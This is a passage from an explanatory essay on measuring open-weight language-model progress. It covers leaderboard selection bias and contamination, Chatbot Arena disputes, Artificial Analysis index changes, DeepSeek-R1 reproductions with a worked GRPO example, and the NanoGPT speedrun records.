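The top of a long ranking would be misleading even if nobody cheated. Every test score is partly luck, because another set of equally hard questions would give a slightly different result. For a model that gets about half of 1,000 questions right, the standard error from this source alone is roughly 1.6 percentage points.

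Suppose developers submit 1,000 models whose true quality varies around an average with a standard deviation of one point, and suppose the luck in each score also has a standard deviation of one point. The two kinds of variation combine, so the published scores have a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²), or 1.41 points. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The top model will therefore lead the average by

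3.24 × 1.41 ≈ 4.6 points

Quality and luck contribute equally to the spread in scores, so on average each accounts for half of the winner's lead over the average model, or about 2.3 points. On a fresh test of the same difficulty, the winner would probably lose the 2.3 points that came from luck, although nobody did anything wrong. It is probably not the best model either, since the best of the 1,000 is about 3.2 points above average in true quality.

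The top score also depends on the number of entries. With ten models from the same population, the winner would lead the average by about 2.2 points, of which 1.1 are real. If the entries grow from ten to 1,000 and developers' methods don't improve, the top score still rises by 2.4 points. That rise would look like progress on a chart of the best score over time, but half of it would be luck.

Fine-tunes of one base model probably differ less in quality than this example assumes. If the standard deviation of true quality is half a point and the luck stays the same, the top model leads by about 3.6 points, of which only 0.7 reflect true quality. The calculation slightly overstates the problem because it treats each model's luck as independent, while models that answer the same questions share some of it. But the effect is hard to avoid, and it is largest in the crowded rankings of derivatives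 that people cited as proof of rapid community progress.

A developer can get an unbiased score by picking the best model on one set of questions and reporting its score on another, but few public rankings use separate sets.

### Testing on fresh questions

Fresh questions also expose contamination. A model that can solve half of a test's questions and has memorised a tenth of them will score 55%, and the score alone won't show that the extra five points came from memorisation.

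In 2024, researchers at the data company Scale AI wrote more than 1,200 new problems to match the difficulty and style of GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. They kept the new set private and tested open and closed models on both. The first version of their study reported drops in accuracy of up to 13% on the new problems, and a revised version put the largest drop at 8%. Microsoft's Phi models and those from the French company Mistral showed the clearest signs of overfitting, at almost every size. The leading closed models lost little or no accuracy. Models that were better at reproducing GSM8K's questions also tended to lose more accuracy, which is what contamination would produce.

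Even the models whose scores dropped most solved many of the new problems, so contamination explained only part of their original scores. But a few points matter a great deal when dozens of entries are within one point of each other. The drops also differed between model families, which changed the models' ranking.

### Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, which the team behind Vicuna started in 2023, avoids fixed questions altogether. A visitor types any prompt, gets answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The operators turn the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that model i beats model j depends on the difference between their skill levels:

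P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

New prompts arrive on the Arena every day, so nobody can memorise the test. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, argued that companies could still skew the rankings in their favour. They combined data on 2 million votes and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. The team disclosed that most of its members worked at Cohere, whose open-weight models compete on the Arena.

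The best-known finding of "The Leaderboard Illusion" is that the Arena let some companies test unreleased models privately and choose which one to publish. Meta tested 27 private variants in one month before the release of Llama 4. If all 27 had been equally good and each rating had a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating would have been about 20 points too high on average, by chance alone. A 20-point lead corresponds to winning 53% of votes instead of 50%. That difference is tiny to a user, but it can move a model several places in a crowded ranking.

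Meta advertised a second-place Arena rating for Llama 4 Maverick, but that rating came from an experimental version tuned for conversation, which Meta hadn't released. When the Arena's operators added the version whose weights people could download, it ranked 32nd. The first rating would therefore have misled anyone who used it to judge open-weight models.

The Arena also gives companies data, since a model's developer can see what users ask it. Singh and colleagues estimated how the data was divided.

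| Group | Share of Arena data |
|---|---|
| All closed models | 61.4% |
| of which OpenAI | 20.4% |
| of which Google | 19.2% |
| 83 open-weight models | 29.7% |
| 41 fully open-source models | 8.9% |

The average open-weight model received less than 0.4% of the Arena's data. One reason was that the Arena showed some companies' models far more often. On some days, as many as 34% of the comparisons included an OpenAI or Google model, about ten times the highest rate for a non-profit such as the Allen Institute for AI. Another reason was that the operators had quietly stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, though the official list of retired models named only 47. Of those 205, 64% were open-weight or open-source.

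"The Leaderboard Illusion" tested the value of Arena data by training versions of a model with different amounts of it. Raising the share from none to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of prompts taken from the Arena, from 23.5% to 49.9%, a relative gain of 112%. A language model judges ArenaHard, so the gain in votes from real people may well be smaller. The result still suggests that a company can learn what Arena users like without making its model better at anything else.

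The Arena's operators rejected much of this. They said they had announced their policy on private testing in March 2024, that any developer could use it, and that they published a score only for the model a company released. They called the paper's simulation of the advantage flawed because it treated the variants as equally good, when companies test variants because some are better. They also counted about 41% of the data as going to open models. The paper's total for the open-weight and open-source groups together is 38.6%, so the two sides disagree less about shares than it seemed.

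The objection about the simulation is partly right. Choosing the best of 27 variants selects for real quality as well as luck, as in the example with 1,000 models, and new votes after the release gradually reduce the effect of luck. But the operators' reply doesn't remove the unfairness, because a student group that submits one model gets one chance at a lucky score, while a large company can have 27.

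### How few votes decide first place

In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) tested how easily the ranking changes, using a public set of 57,477 Arena votes on 64 models. They calculated how much each vote affected the gap between the top two models, then changed the most influential ones. Reversing three votes, deleting five or adding nine was enough to put a different model first.

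This is a calculation on old data, and an outsider can't reverse other people's votes. Adding votes is more realistic for someone who can recognise a model from its answers, and nine votes is very few. Removing a model from the comparisons could also reorder the remaining models, which makes the Arena's unannounced removals more serious.

Random changes hardly affected the order. Moving the challenger ahead by more than the statistical uncertainty took, on average, about 13 times as many changes as just moving it ahead. The same method could change the top of a basketball team ranking by reversing 15 of 109,892 results. The findings are consistent with the top two models being nearly tied. The Arena can probably separate good models from mediocre ones, but it is much less reliable for telling which of two closely ranked models is better.

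### Intelligence Index v5 and private tests

Test makers have responded to contamination and rising scores by writing harder questions and keeping them secret. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, announced version 5 of its Intelligence Index on 27 October. The index is a weighted average of nine tests of office work, programming, science and general knowledge. Tests with private questions or held-out answers make up 60% of the index, a majority for the first time.

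Open-weight models did much worse on the new version. Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's newest model, scored nine points lower, while the leader's score stayed the same. The earlier scores in this table come from *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026), published on 23 October.

| Model | Version 4.3 | Version 5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | 58 | 58 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra (closed) | 53 | 57 | +4 |
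| Gemini 4 Argon (closed) | 53 | 50 | −3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights promised by 4 November) | 55 | 46 | −9 |

The gap between the best open-weight model and the leader grew from 3 points to 12 within a week. Even 12 points understated the gap, because nobody could download Kimi K3.1 Pro on the day of the announcement. The best models with released weights, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, scored 32, which was 26 points behind the leader and 4 behind Claude Haiku 5.5, a small closed model.

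One explanation is that Moonshot and other developers had trained their models to do well on the old public tests, and the private ones exposed this. The other is that the new tests are harder, so they separate models that looked alike on easier ones. Five of the nine results help distinguish between these explanations. Artificial Analysis did not list which tests make up the private 60%, but the weights of those it describes as private or partly private add up to exactly 60%, so the table counts those tests as the private share.

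| Test | Questions | Weight | Best open-weight model | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (tasks on a computer's command line) | Public | 10% | 67% | 67% (the same model, Kimi K3.1 Pro) |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to real software projects) | Private | 15% | 28% | 46% |
| CritPt v2, hard questions (research physics) | Private | 10% | 45% | 72% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (scientific research tasks) | Public | 15% | 34% | 63% |
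| HLE-Diamond (expert questions in many subjects) | Public | 10% | 37% | 68% |

The results on the two programming tests look like evidence of gaming, but the tests also measure different things. Kimi outscored every closed model on the public test, which was already part of the old index. On the private test, the best open-weight model was DeepSeek's, at 28%, so Kimi presumably scored no higher. FrontierCode gives an attempt zero if it fails any check that would stop a project's maintainer from accepting the change, and a model can be good at command-line tasks and still write code that a maintainer would refuse.

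The rest of the table suggests that public questions did not inflate the open-weight models' scores. If they had, the gap should be smallest on public tests, but that is where the two largest gaps are. Kimi trailed Claude Opus 5.5 by 25 points on Terminal-Bench-Science and by 31 on HLE-Diamond. Given their weights in the index, those two tests account for about 7 of the 12 points between the models. Terminal-Bench-Science was new to the index, so developers had less reason to prepare for it. HLE-Diamond is a refined set of questions from *Humanity's Last Exam*, an older public test, so developers have had plenty of time to train on it.

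Artificial Analysis also removed the public questions from AA-Omniscience, which tests factual knowledge and whether models make up answers, along with questions that had become too easy. Scores fell by an average of 2 points and a median of 0.6. If many models had memorised the public questions, the drop should have been larger, but these figures can't rule out a large drop for a few models.

Removing easy questions from a test can widen the gap between two models even when their abilities stay the same. The full CritPt v2 physics test has 70 questions, but the index uses only 40, leaving out the 30 that seven frontier models had solved on every attempt. If GPT-6 Astra and Kimi could both solve all 30, their scores of 72% and 45% on the other 40 would become 84% and 69% on the full test, and the gap would shrink from 27 points to 15.

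Even before version 5 of the index, open-weight models were further behind on hard tests than they were overall. In April, *Recent open weights model launches*, a post by Artificial Analysis, put them 6 points behind on the whole index. On the physics test then in use, the three best scored between 4% and 12%, while the leading closed model scored 27%. Version 5 gives more weight to the kind of test that open-weight models did poorly on.

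Harder tests therefore probably explain most of the nine-point fall, though gaming may explain some of it, particularly in programming. The clearest check would be to test the same models on old public questions and new private ones of equal difficulty, as the Scale AI team did with school mathematics.

Private tests also have drawbacks. Outsiders can't inspect the questions, so they have to trust the company. The questions take experts a long time to write, and the tests are small. On a test with 66 tasks, such as Terminal-Bench 4.0, a score of 67% has a standard error of nearly 6 points, so Kimi's first place there may be luck. The questions also aren't fully private, because a company that tests a closed model must send them to the model's developer. Testers had to send their questions to Moonshot until it released the weights of K3.1 Pro.

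The amount of computing a model uses for each answer matters even more. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, which cost ten times as much per task. That range is almost twice the gap between Kimi and the leader. A score is hard to interpret without its effort setting, and someone with modest hardware may not be able to run an open-weight model at the setting behind its published score.

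### Comparing scores over time

Each new version of the Artificial Analysis index makes its scores hard to compare with earlier ones. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis upgraded three tests, removed one and changed the weights, and it made more changes of this kind in October. The gap between open-weight and closed models was about 13 points in spring 2025, 6 in April 2026, and, in October, 3 under the old version and 12 under the new one. Only the first two figures come from the same version, so only they clearly show that the gap had narrowed.

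The new version isn't much use for measuring past progress either. Raschka (2026), a researcher who keeps a public gallery of language models, found version 5 totals for only 15 of the 110 models in it on 2 November. He warns that scores from different versions may differ because the tests changed.

For comparisons over time, Artificial Analysis now publishes a separate Progress Index, which uses item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its simplest form, the method gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty b, and estimates both together from all the results:

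P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

A model with ability 1 has a 50% chance of answering a question of difficulty 1 correctly and an 88% chance on one of difficulty −1. Replacing easy questions with hard ones lowers its percentage of correct answers but not its estimated ability. Two models that never took the same test can be compared if other models have answered questions from both tests.

Kimi K3.1 Pro's standing depends heavily on the scale used. It was 11 or 12 points behind the best closed models on the Intelligence Index, but on the Progress Index it had reached a level that a closed American model had reached 93 days earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). No single ability value θ can describe Kimi well, because it came first at command-line tasks but got only about half of the leader's score on expert questions.

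### Which scores to trust

Scores are most trustworthy when a model and its own base are tested with the same program and settings, on questions written after the training data was collected. Very little of the evidence for community progress meets that standard. The LLaMA results from Dettmers and colleagues and Gudibande and colleagues come closest, since each team tested the untuned and fine-tuned versions side by side, though on old questions. The teams found that cheap fine-tuning made models much better at conversation, while scores on knowledge tests rose or fell depending on the training data and the size of the base model.

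The Open LLM Leaderboard is still good evidence about base models, because the score differences between a 7-billion and a 65-billion-parameter model are far larger than luck or contamination could produce, provided the same program scored both. The best derivatives often led one another by no more than picking the top scores from hundreds of entries would produce by chance, and some had been trained on the test questions, so the leaderboard is poor evidence about them. The rise in the top score between 2023 and 2025 shows some progress, but its slope is not a reliable measure of the rate of improvement.

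Arena ratings are useful for sorting models into broad tiers by how much people enjoy talking to them. A higher rating doesn't show that a model knows more or reasons better, and a rating for an unreleased variant isn't reliable evidence about the weights people can download.

The Intelligence Index is probably the best of these measures for comparing finished models on one date. The Progress Index is a better basis for claims about speed, but it is new and outsiders have had little time to check it. Both mostly compare models from funded labs. Since Hugging Face closed its leaderboard in March 2025, neither the Arena nor Artificial Analysis has taken over testing thousands of derivatives against their base models. The tests have improved, but it is therefore harder now than in 2023 to measure how much the community is adding to released weights.

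## Reproducing DeepSeek-R1 in 2025

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of R1, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers, and described how it had trained the model. As with LLaMA, a funded lab had paid for the base model and outsiders built on it in public. This time they had permission, because DeepSeek chose the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, and they could copy the training method as well as modify the model.

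Developers trying to reproduce R1 still had gaps to fill. A post on the Open Source Initiative's forum, *DeepSeek-R1: does it conform to OSAID?*, pointed out that DeepSeek had released neither detailed information about its training data nor the code it used to process the data and train the model.

### Training on answers that a program can check

DeepSeek began with V3-Base, its own 671-billion-parameter base model. It trained a first version, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, without showing it examples of how to reason. The training questions covered mathematics, programming, science and logic. For each attempt, a program compared the final answer with the known one or ran the code against tests, then gave one reward for a correct result and another for using the required format. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check automatically.

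According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during this training. AIME is a math contest for strong American high-school students, with 30 questions whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. The model's answers also grew much longer, and it began rechecking its own steps.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek made R1 by fine-tuning V3-Base on cleaned-up examples and alternating reinforcement learning with more fine-tuning. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, only slightly better than R1-Zero and level with OpenAI's closed model o1. The extra stages mainly improved everyday behaviour. On a test of following instructions, R1 scored 83.3% and R1-Zero 46.6%.

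DeepSeek reported that training R1 took 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. That figure excludes pretraining V3-Base on 14.8 trillion tokens and trial runs on a smaller model.

### One GRPO group worked by hand

The algorithm behind R1 is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek had published eleven months earlier in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The usual method at the time, PPO, trains a second network to predict how well an attempt will do, so that an attempt earns credit only for beating expectations. This second network is typically about as large as the model itself. GRPO saves that memory by having the model answer each question several times and using the group's average reward as the expectation. Each attempt i gets an advantage:

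Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here r is the list of rewards in the group and std is their standard deviation. Suppose the question is how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or 5. There are 33 multiples of 3, 20 multiples of 5 and 6 multiples of both, so the answer is 33 + 20 − 6 = 47. The model makes four attempts, and this example ignores the reward for format.

| Attempt | Working | Answer | Reward | Reward minus average | Advantage |
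|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Counts multiples of 15 twice | 53 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 2 | Subtracts the 6 multiples of 15 | 47 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.73 |
| 3 | Counts multiples of 15 twice | 53 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 4 | Subtracts 7 by mistake | 46 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the correct attempt gets 0.75/0.433 = 1.73. Training then adjusts the weights to increase

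(1/G) Σ [min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1−ε, 1+ε)Aᵢ) − β·KL]

G is the number of attempts, and ρᵢ is the probability of attempt i under the new weights divided by its probability under the weights that generated it. Making attempt 2 more likely and the others less likely increases the total. The clip limits how far one update can go. If ε is 0.2, making attempt 2 more than 1.2 times as likely as before does not increase the total further. The KL term penalises drift from a reference copy of the model, and β sets the size of the penalty.

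Every token in attempt 2 gets the same advantage of 1.73, including tokens in wasted or mistaken steps. An attempt that reached 47 by luck would get it too. The method works because sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than luck does, and the difference adds up over millions of attempts.

A rare success counts for more than a common one. If three of the four attempts had been correct, each correct one would have had an advantage of only 0.58. If all four had been right or all four wrong, the group would have carried no information. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) describes a common variant of GRPO that drops such groups.

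DeepSeek used 16 attempts per question. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has about a 28% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts, while one that solves it 0.1% of the time has less than a 2% chance. A model can therefore learn very little through GRPO from problems far beyond its current ability.

GRPO alone produced a useful but modest gain in DeepSeek's 2024 experiment, raising a 7B model's score on the MATH competition problems from 46.8% to 51.7%. DeepSeek capped answers at 1,024 tokens in that experiment, while R1-Zero could write 32,768 and later 65,536. The longer limit and the much stronger base model probably explain most of the difference between that gain and the results that caused excitement in 2025.

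### What the community built, and when

Outside developers had begun trying to reproduce OpenAI's o1 before R1 appeared. NovaSky, a team at Berkeley, had put *Sky-T1* online by 9 January. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) also set out to match o1 in *s1*, using reasoning written by Google's Gemini. They published after R1's release and compared their model with it, but their method did not draw on DeepSeek's. Both teams used distillation without reinforcement learning.

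The other three projects were responses to R1. *TinyZero* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) copied the R1-Zero method on a number puzzle. Luo, Tan and colleagues made DeepScaleR by applying reinforcement learning to a very small model. It was out by 15 February, the date Featherless' *DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview* (2025) gives for a copy of it. Hugging Face's *Open R1* (2025) set out to rebuild the whole process in public.

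| Project | Starting model | Training data | Stated compute | AIME 2024, before and after | What it reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky-T1, by 9 January | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 17,000 examples, with reasoning from QwQ-32B-Preview | 152 H100-hours, about $450 | 16.7% to 43.3% | o1-preview's mathematics scores |
| TinyZero, by 24 January | Qwen2.5, 3B | Number puzzles | Two GPUs, hours not stated | – | R1-Zero's method, in a toy task |
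| s1, late January | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 1,000 examples, with reasoning from Gemini | 7 H100-hours | 26.7% to 56.7% | o1's gains from longer thinking |
| DeepScaleR, by 15 February | DeepSeek's distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 40,000 problems with answers | 3,800 A100-hours, about $4,500 | 28.8% to 43.1% | Reinforcement learning on a small model |
| OpenR1-Distill-7B, 26 May | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 350,000 examples, with reasoning from R1 | None stated | 52.7% after | DeepSeek's own distilled 7B model |

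All five projects depend on Alibaba's Qwen models, and QwQ, which supplied the reasoning for Sky-T1, also comes from Alibaba.

### The effect in a toy task

TinyZero's puzzle, Countdown, gives the model a few numbers and a target to reach by arithmetic. With 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 22, one answer is 3 × 5 + 7. The task suits GRPO-style training very well because a program can generate endless puzzles and check any answer at once. Pan and colleagues reported that their small model learned to try combinations and check them, the behaviour DeepSeek had described in R1-Zero.

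The reproduction was working within four days of R1's release, and it confirmed that the basic effect did not need DeepSeek's hardware or a huge model. However, trying combinations of three or four numbers is a narrow skill, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method would work on harder problems.

### Small models that do well at competition mathematics

By the middle of February, several outside teams had small models that scored well on AIME, and the smallest training runs used very little compute. Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned a 32B model for 26 minutes on 16 GPUs, having concentrated on choosing the examples. They started with 59,000 questions, removed those that Qwen models could already solve, and picked 1,000 from 50 fields, favouring long chains of reasoning. Training on all 59,000 was hardly better, and training on a random 1,000 was much worse.

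Fine-tuning alone took the model to 50.0%. The remaining 6.7 points came at answering time, from adding the word "Wait" whenever the model tried to finish, so that it kept thinking. Doing this up to six times helped, and after that the scores levelled off.

DeepScaleR is the best evidence that outsiders could use reinforcement learning itself to improve a model with little compute. Luo and colleagues estimated that copying DeepSeek's settings would take at least 70,000 A100-hours even for a 1.5B model. They cut this to 3,800 by starting from a model that could already reason and by limiting the length of answers at first, then raising the limit in stages. Later re-runs of their recipe scored 40.4% and 42.3%, close to the original 43.1%.

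That starting model was one of six that DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 examples, mostly reasoning from R1's training. DeepScaleR is therefore a rare clear case of one group's training adding to another's, as the Google memo had predicted. In 2023, nearly all the LLaMA teams had started from Meta's base weights instead. However, DeepSeek, the first group in this case, was a funded lab.

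The scores need some caution because the AIME set has only 30 questions. Each question is worth 3.3 points, and a score near 50% has a standard error of about 9 points. NovaSky measured untuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct at 16.7%, while Muennighoff and colleagues measured it at 26.7%, a difference of three questions. DeepScaleR's lead over o1-preview, 43.1% to 40.0%, is less than one question.

The gains were also specialised, as Sky-T1 and s1 matched o1-preview only in competition mathematics. Sky-T1 scored slightly higher than o1-preview on AIME, but on the GPQA science test it scored 56.8% against o1-preview's 75.2%. The s1 model showed the same pattern, scoring 59.6% on GPQA against 73.3% for o1-preview.

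### Matching R1 itself

None of these teams matched R1. Hugging Face made the serious attempt, which began within days of the release. It set out to copy first DeepSeek's distilled models, then the reinforcement learning that produced R1-Zero, and finally the full training process from base model to R1.

Hugging Face's *Open-R1*, a progress report from the project's first week, describes checking DeepSeek's published scores as the first task. Hugging Face's scores for the distilled models were mostly close to DeepSeek's. The largest gap on AIME was for the 70B Llama version, which scored 70.0% in DeepSeek's tests and 63.0% in Hugging Face's.

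On 10 February the team released 220,000 examples of R1's reasoning on mathematics problems, and on 26 May it declared the first step complete. Its 7B model scored 52.7% on AIME, against 51.3% for DeepSeek's equivalent. It did slightly better on programming but worse on MATH-500, a 500-question subset of MATH (89.0% against 93.5%). This was the easiest part to reproduce, and it took 18 weeks, compared with four days for the toy version. The project's news list ends there, with no announcement that the second or third step was complete.

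Hugging Face reported in March that a 32B model trained on R1's solutions to programming problems had beaten R1 on a new set of olympiad programming questions. This is a real gain on one kind of task, and cheap fine-tuning had produced this sort of specialisation since 2023.

DeepSeek released an improved R1 at the end of May, within days of Hugging Face's announcement. The new version scored well above the January one, so by the time outsiders had matched a 7B derivative of R1, R1 itself had improved.

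Price alone does not explain why nobody in the community finished reproducing R1. DeepSeek's $294,000 is 65 times what DeepScaleR cost, but many start-ups could raise it. A reproduction would also have needed 512 GPUs running together for about twelve days, software that could train a 671-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, and substitutes for the unpublished questions and code. Those would have been harder for a small company or a group of volunteers to get than the money.

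### What reinforcement learning adds

DeepSeek's own explanation leans towards elicitation. *DeepSeek-R1* concludes that pretrained models already have substantial potential for complex reasoning, and that hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computing power bring it out. DeepSeek notes that V3-Base was trained on a lot of mathematics and code, and on web pages containing answers written by OpenAI's models. The base model could therefore produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning could pick out the good ones.

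The arithmetic of GRPO supports this up to a point, since the model learns only from questions that it sometimes solves. But the range of those questions can grow. A model that becomes reliable at counting problems may start to occasionally solve harder problems that include counting as a step, and GRPO can then train it on those. R1-Zero's accuracy on the hardest problems in MATH rose from about 55% to 90%, but those two figures don't show whether the model found new methods or became more consistent with old ones.

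The s1 results look like elicitation. A thousand examples can't contain much mathematics, and the team found that only 53.6% of them had the right answer. The model still improved by 23 points before the "Wait" trick was added, presumably because it already had most of the necessary knowledge and learned to keep working on a problem.

In mid-2025, researchers at the University of Washington and elsewhere ran this kind of reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, giving rewards at random in one experiment and only for wrong answers in another. In both, the model still made most of the gain on MATH-500 that it made with correct rewards. In GRPO, random rewards give every attempt an expected advantage of zero, so the model can't have been learning which answers were right. The researchers thought the training strengthened habits the model already had, particularly working through a problem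 in something like computer code, which in Qwen's case was associated with better answers. Llama models and the open OLMo models mostly failed to improve in the same way.

Another group of researchers offered contamination as an explanation. They gave Qwen2.5 only the opening part of each MATH-500 question, and it could often complete the question word for word and then answer it. It could not do this with problems published after the model was released. When they trained it on newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced lasting gains. If a model has memorised answers that it doesn't reliably produce, almost any training that makes its output more consistent could raise its score.

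This casts some doubt on AIME 2024 results as well, since the contest took place seven months before Alibaba released Qwen2.5. Muennighoff's team and DeepSeek both removed training text that shared long strings of words with test questions, but DeepSeek concedes that this method misses paraphrases. Neither team could remove anything from Qwen's pretraining data.

Contamination is a poor explanation for R1's own gains. DeepSeek also tested its models on China's 2024 national mathematics olympiad, which took place after V3-Base's training data ends. R1-Zero scored 88.1% and the chat version of V3 scored 43.2%, so most of the gain appeared on questions the base model could not have read.

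Repeated sampling separates the two explanations more directly, and it shows that much of the gain from better training was in reliability. Researchers at Tsinghua University reported in April 2025 that models trained this way beat their base models when each had one attempt per problem, but that with enough attempts the base models solved as many problems or more. *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a milder version of this pattern between two training methods. On mathematics problems, 1.5B models trained with its modified GRPO beat those trained with standard GRPO by 6.0 points with one attempt, and by 2.1 points on a measure that allows four.

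Reliability may matter as much as new ability to someone using the model, but the base model sets much of the limit on performance. DeepSeek trained all six of its distilled models on the same 800,000 examples, and Hugging Face measured these scores.

| Distilled from R1 | AIME 2024 | GPQA (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5B | 30.7% | 35.8% | 16.1% |
| Qwen, 7B | 50.8% | 50.5% | 37.4% |
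| Llama, 8B | 43.9% | 46.7% | 37.4% |
| Qwen, 14B | 65.9% | 61.5% | 51.3% |
| Qwen, 32B | 69.7% | 63.1% | 56.0% |
| Llama, 70B | 63.0% | 67.4% | 55.9% |

Models trained on the same data scored from 30.7% to 69.7% on AIME. The 14B Qwen model scored higher on AIME than a Llama model five times its size, but lower on science and programming. Qwen's pretraining data may have included far more mathematics than Llama's, or it may have included the AIME questions.

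## The NanoGPT speedrun and agents that run experiments

The outside teams that worked on LLaMA and R1 all started from weights that a funded lab had pretrained. Contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun work on pretraining itself, competing to train a language model from scratch to a fixed level of quality in the least time on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs. The model has 124 million parameters, about 1/54 as many as LLaMA-7B, so people can try a lot of ideas.

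The competition grew out of work by Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI. In May 2024 he trained a copy of the smallest GPT-2 model in 45 minutes on this hardware. The researcher Keller Jordan then invited others to match the quality of Karpathy's model in less time. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) lists the rules and the early records.

### What counts as a record

The target is a loss of 3.28 on a fixed sample of web text that the model did not train on. Loss is the natural logarithm of perplexity, so 3.28 corresponds to a perplexity of about 27. Contributors may change almost anything about the model and its training except the text.

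Running the same code twice gives slightly different losses, so a lucky run could look like a record. Contributors must publish enough runs to show at the 1% significance level that the code's average loss meets the target. Suppose five runs finish at 3.278, 3.279, 3.277, 3.280 and 3.278. All five meet the target, but if the true average were exactly 3.28, results this good would turn up about 1.7% of the time. That is above the 1% limit, so the entry fails. Ten runs with the same average and spread would pass easily. The public rankings of LLaMA derivatives had no comparable protection.

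A contributor who tries hundreds of versions will still find a few that pass by chance. But all the code is public and the next contributor usually starts from the current record, so others should soon notice if a gain was only luck.

### From 45 minutes to 77.5 seconds

The table gives Jordan's first 21 records, with some neighbouring ones combined, and the times that followed.

| Record | Date | Minutes | Main change |
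|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 May 2024 | 45 | Karpathy's baseline |
| 2 | 6 June 2024 | 31.4 | Better learning rate; a newer way of encoding token positions |
| 3 | 4 October 2024 | 24.9 | Muon, a new optimizer |
| 4 | 11 October 2024 | 22.3 | Improvements to Muon |
| 5 | 14 October 2024 | 15.2 | Modernised architecture |
| 6 | 18 October 2024 | 13.1 | Muon's extra work divided among the GPUs |
| 7 | 18 October 2024 | 12.0 | Newer version of PyTorch, a standard software library |
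| 8 | 3 November 2024 | 10.8 | Separate weights for reading and predicting tokens |
| 9 | 6 November 2024 | 8.2 | Shortcuts between layers; a softcap, which limits the model's output scores |
| 10–11 | 8–10 November 2024 | 7.2 | 16-bit arithmetic; more shortcuts; doubled learning rate |
| 12 | 19 November 2024 | 5.03 | FlexAttention, a new PyTorch tool, with much longer sequences |
| 13 | 24 November 2024 | 4.66 | Attention window that widens during training |
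| 14–17 | 4–17 December 2024 | 3.57 | Extra embeddings fed into the attention layers; faster code |
| 18 | 4 January 2025 | 3.40 | Tighter softcap |
| 19–21 | 13–26 January 2025 | 2.93 | 8-bit arithmetic in the output layer; smaller batches; other changes |
| 21, re-timed | 1 February 2025 | 3.00 | None; stricter timing rules |
| – | About October 2025 | 2.33 | Many small changes |
| 77 | March 2026 | 1.43 | Many small changes |
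| – | Later in 2026 | 1.33 | Last time before an entry by Recursive, an AI company |
| – | Later in 2026 | 1.29 | Recursive's automated system |

A later copy of the project's page, Jordan's *modded-nanogpt*, lists the October 2025 time. BestHub's *Recursive AI's First Results* reports the last two, 79.7 and 77.5 seconds. Training became about 35 times faster in roughly two years.

The pace changed a great deal in that time. The time it takes for a record to halve is

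halving time = days elapsed × ln 2 / ln(start ÷ end)

From May to early October 2024 the halving time was about 150 days. It fell to 20 days between 4 October and 19 November, rose to 87 days by late January 2025, and was about a year from February 2025 to March 2026.

Progress was fast in the weeks when several people joined Jordan and there were still known techniques to adopt. The softcap and one of the attention patterns followed Gemma 2, Google's family of open-weight models. Upgrading PyTorch saved 8% and adopting FlexAttention saved 30%, and other people had written both.

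Later gains were much smaller. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists 16 changes from the second half of 2025, with rough estimates of the time each saved. The estimates add up to 28 seconds, and none is above 4 seconds. FlexAttention alone had earlier saved 130 seconds, though from a much longer run.

I'm wary of inferring a smooth law from this. The record stayed near three minutes from January to July 2025 and then began falling again, so the pace also depended on who was working on it.

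Jordan's figures also show that nearly all of the early speedup came from the model learning more from each token. Karpathy's run needed 10 billion tokens to reach the target, and the early-2025 version needed 0.73 billion, about 14 times fewer. That version was 15 times faster overall, so the GPUs processed text only slightly faster.

### Muon

The speedrun's best-known contribution is Muon, an optimizer. An optimizer's update to a matrix of weights is itself a matrix, which can be split into independent directions, each with a strength called a singular value. Usually a few directions are far stronger than the rest, so the model learns little along the others. Muon makes all the strengths roughly equal without changing the directions.

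Computing the directions exactly would be too slow to be useful. Muon instead scales the matrix down and applies a polynomial to it five times, which changes each singular value s to

3.4445s − 4.775s³ + 2.0315s⁵

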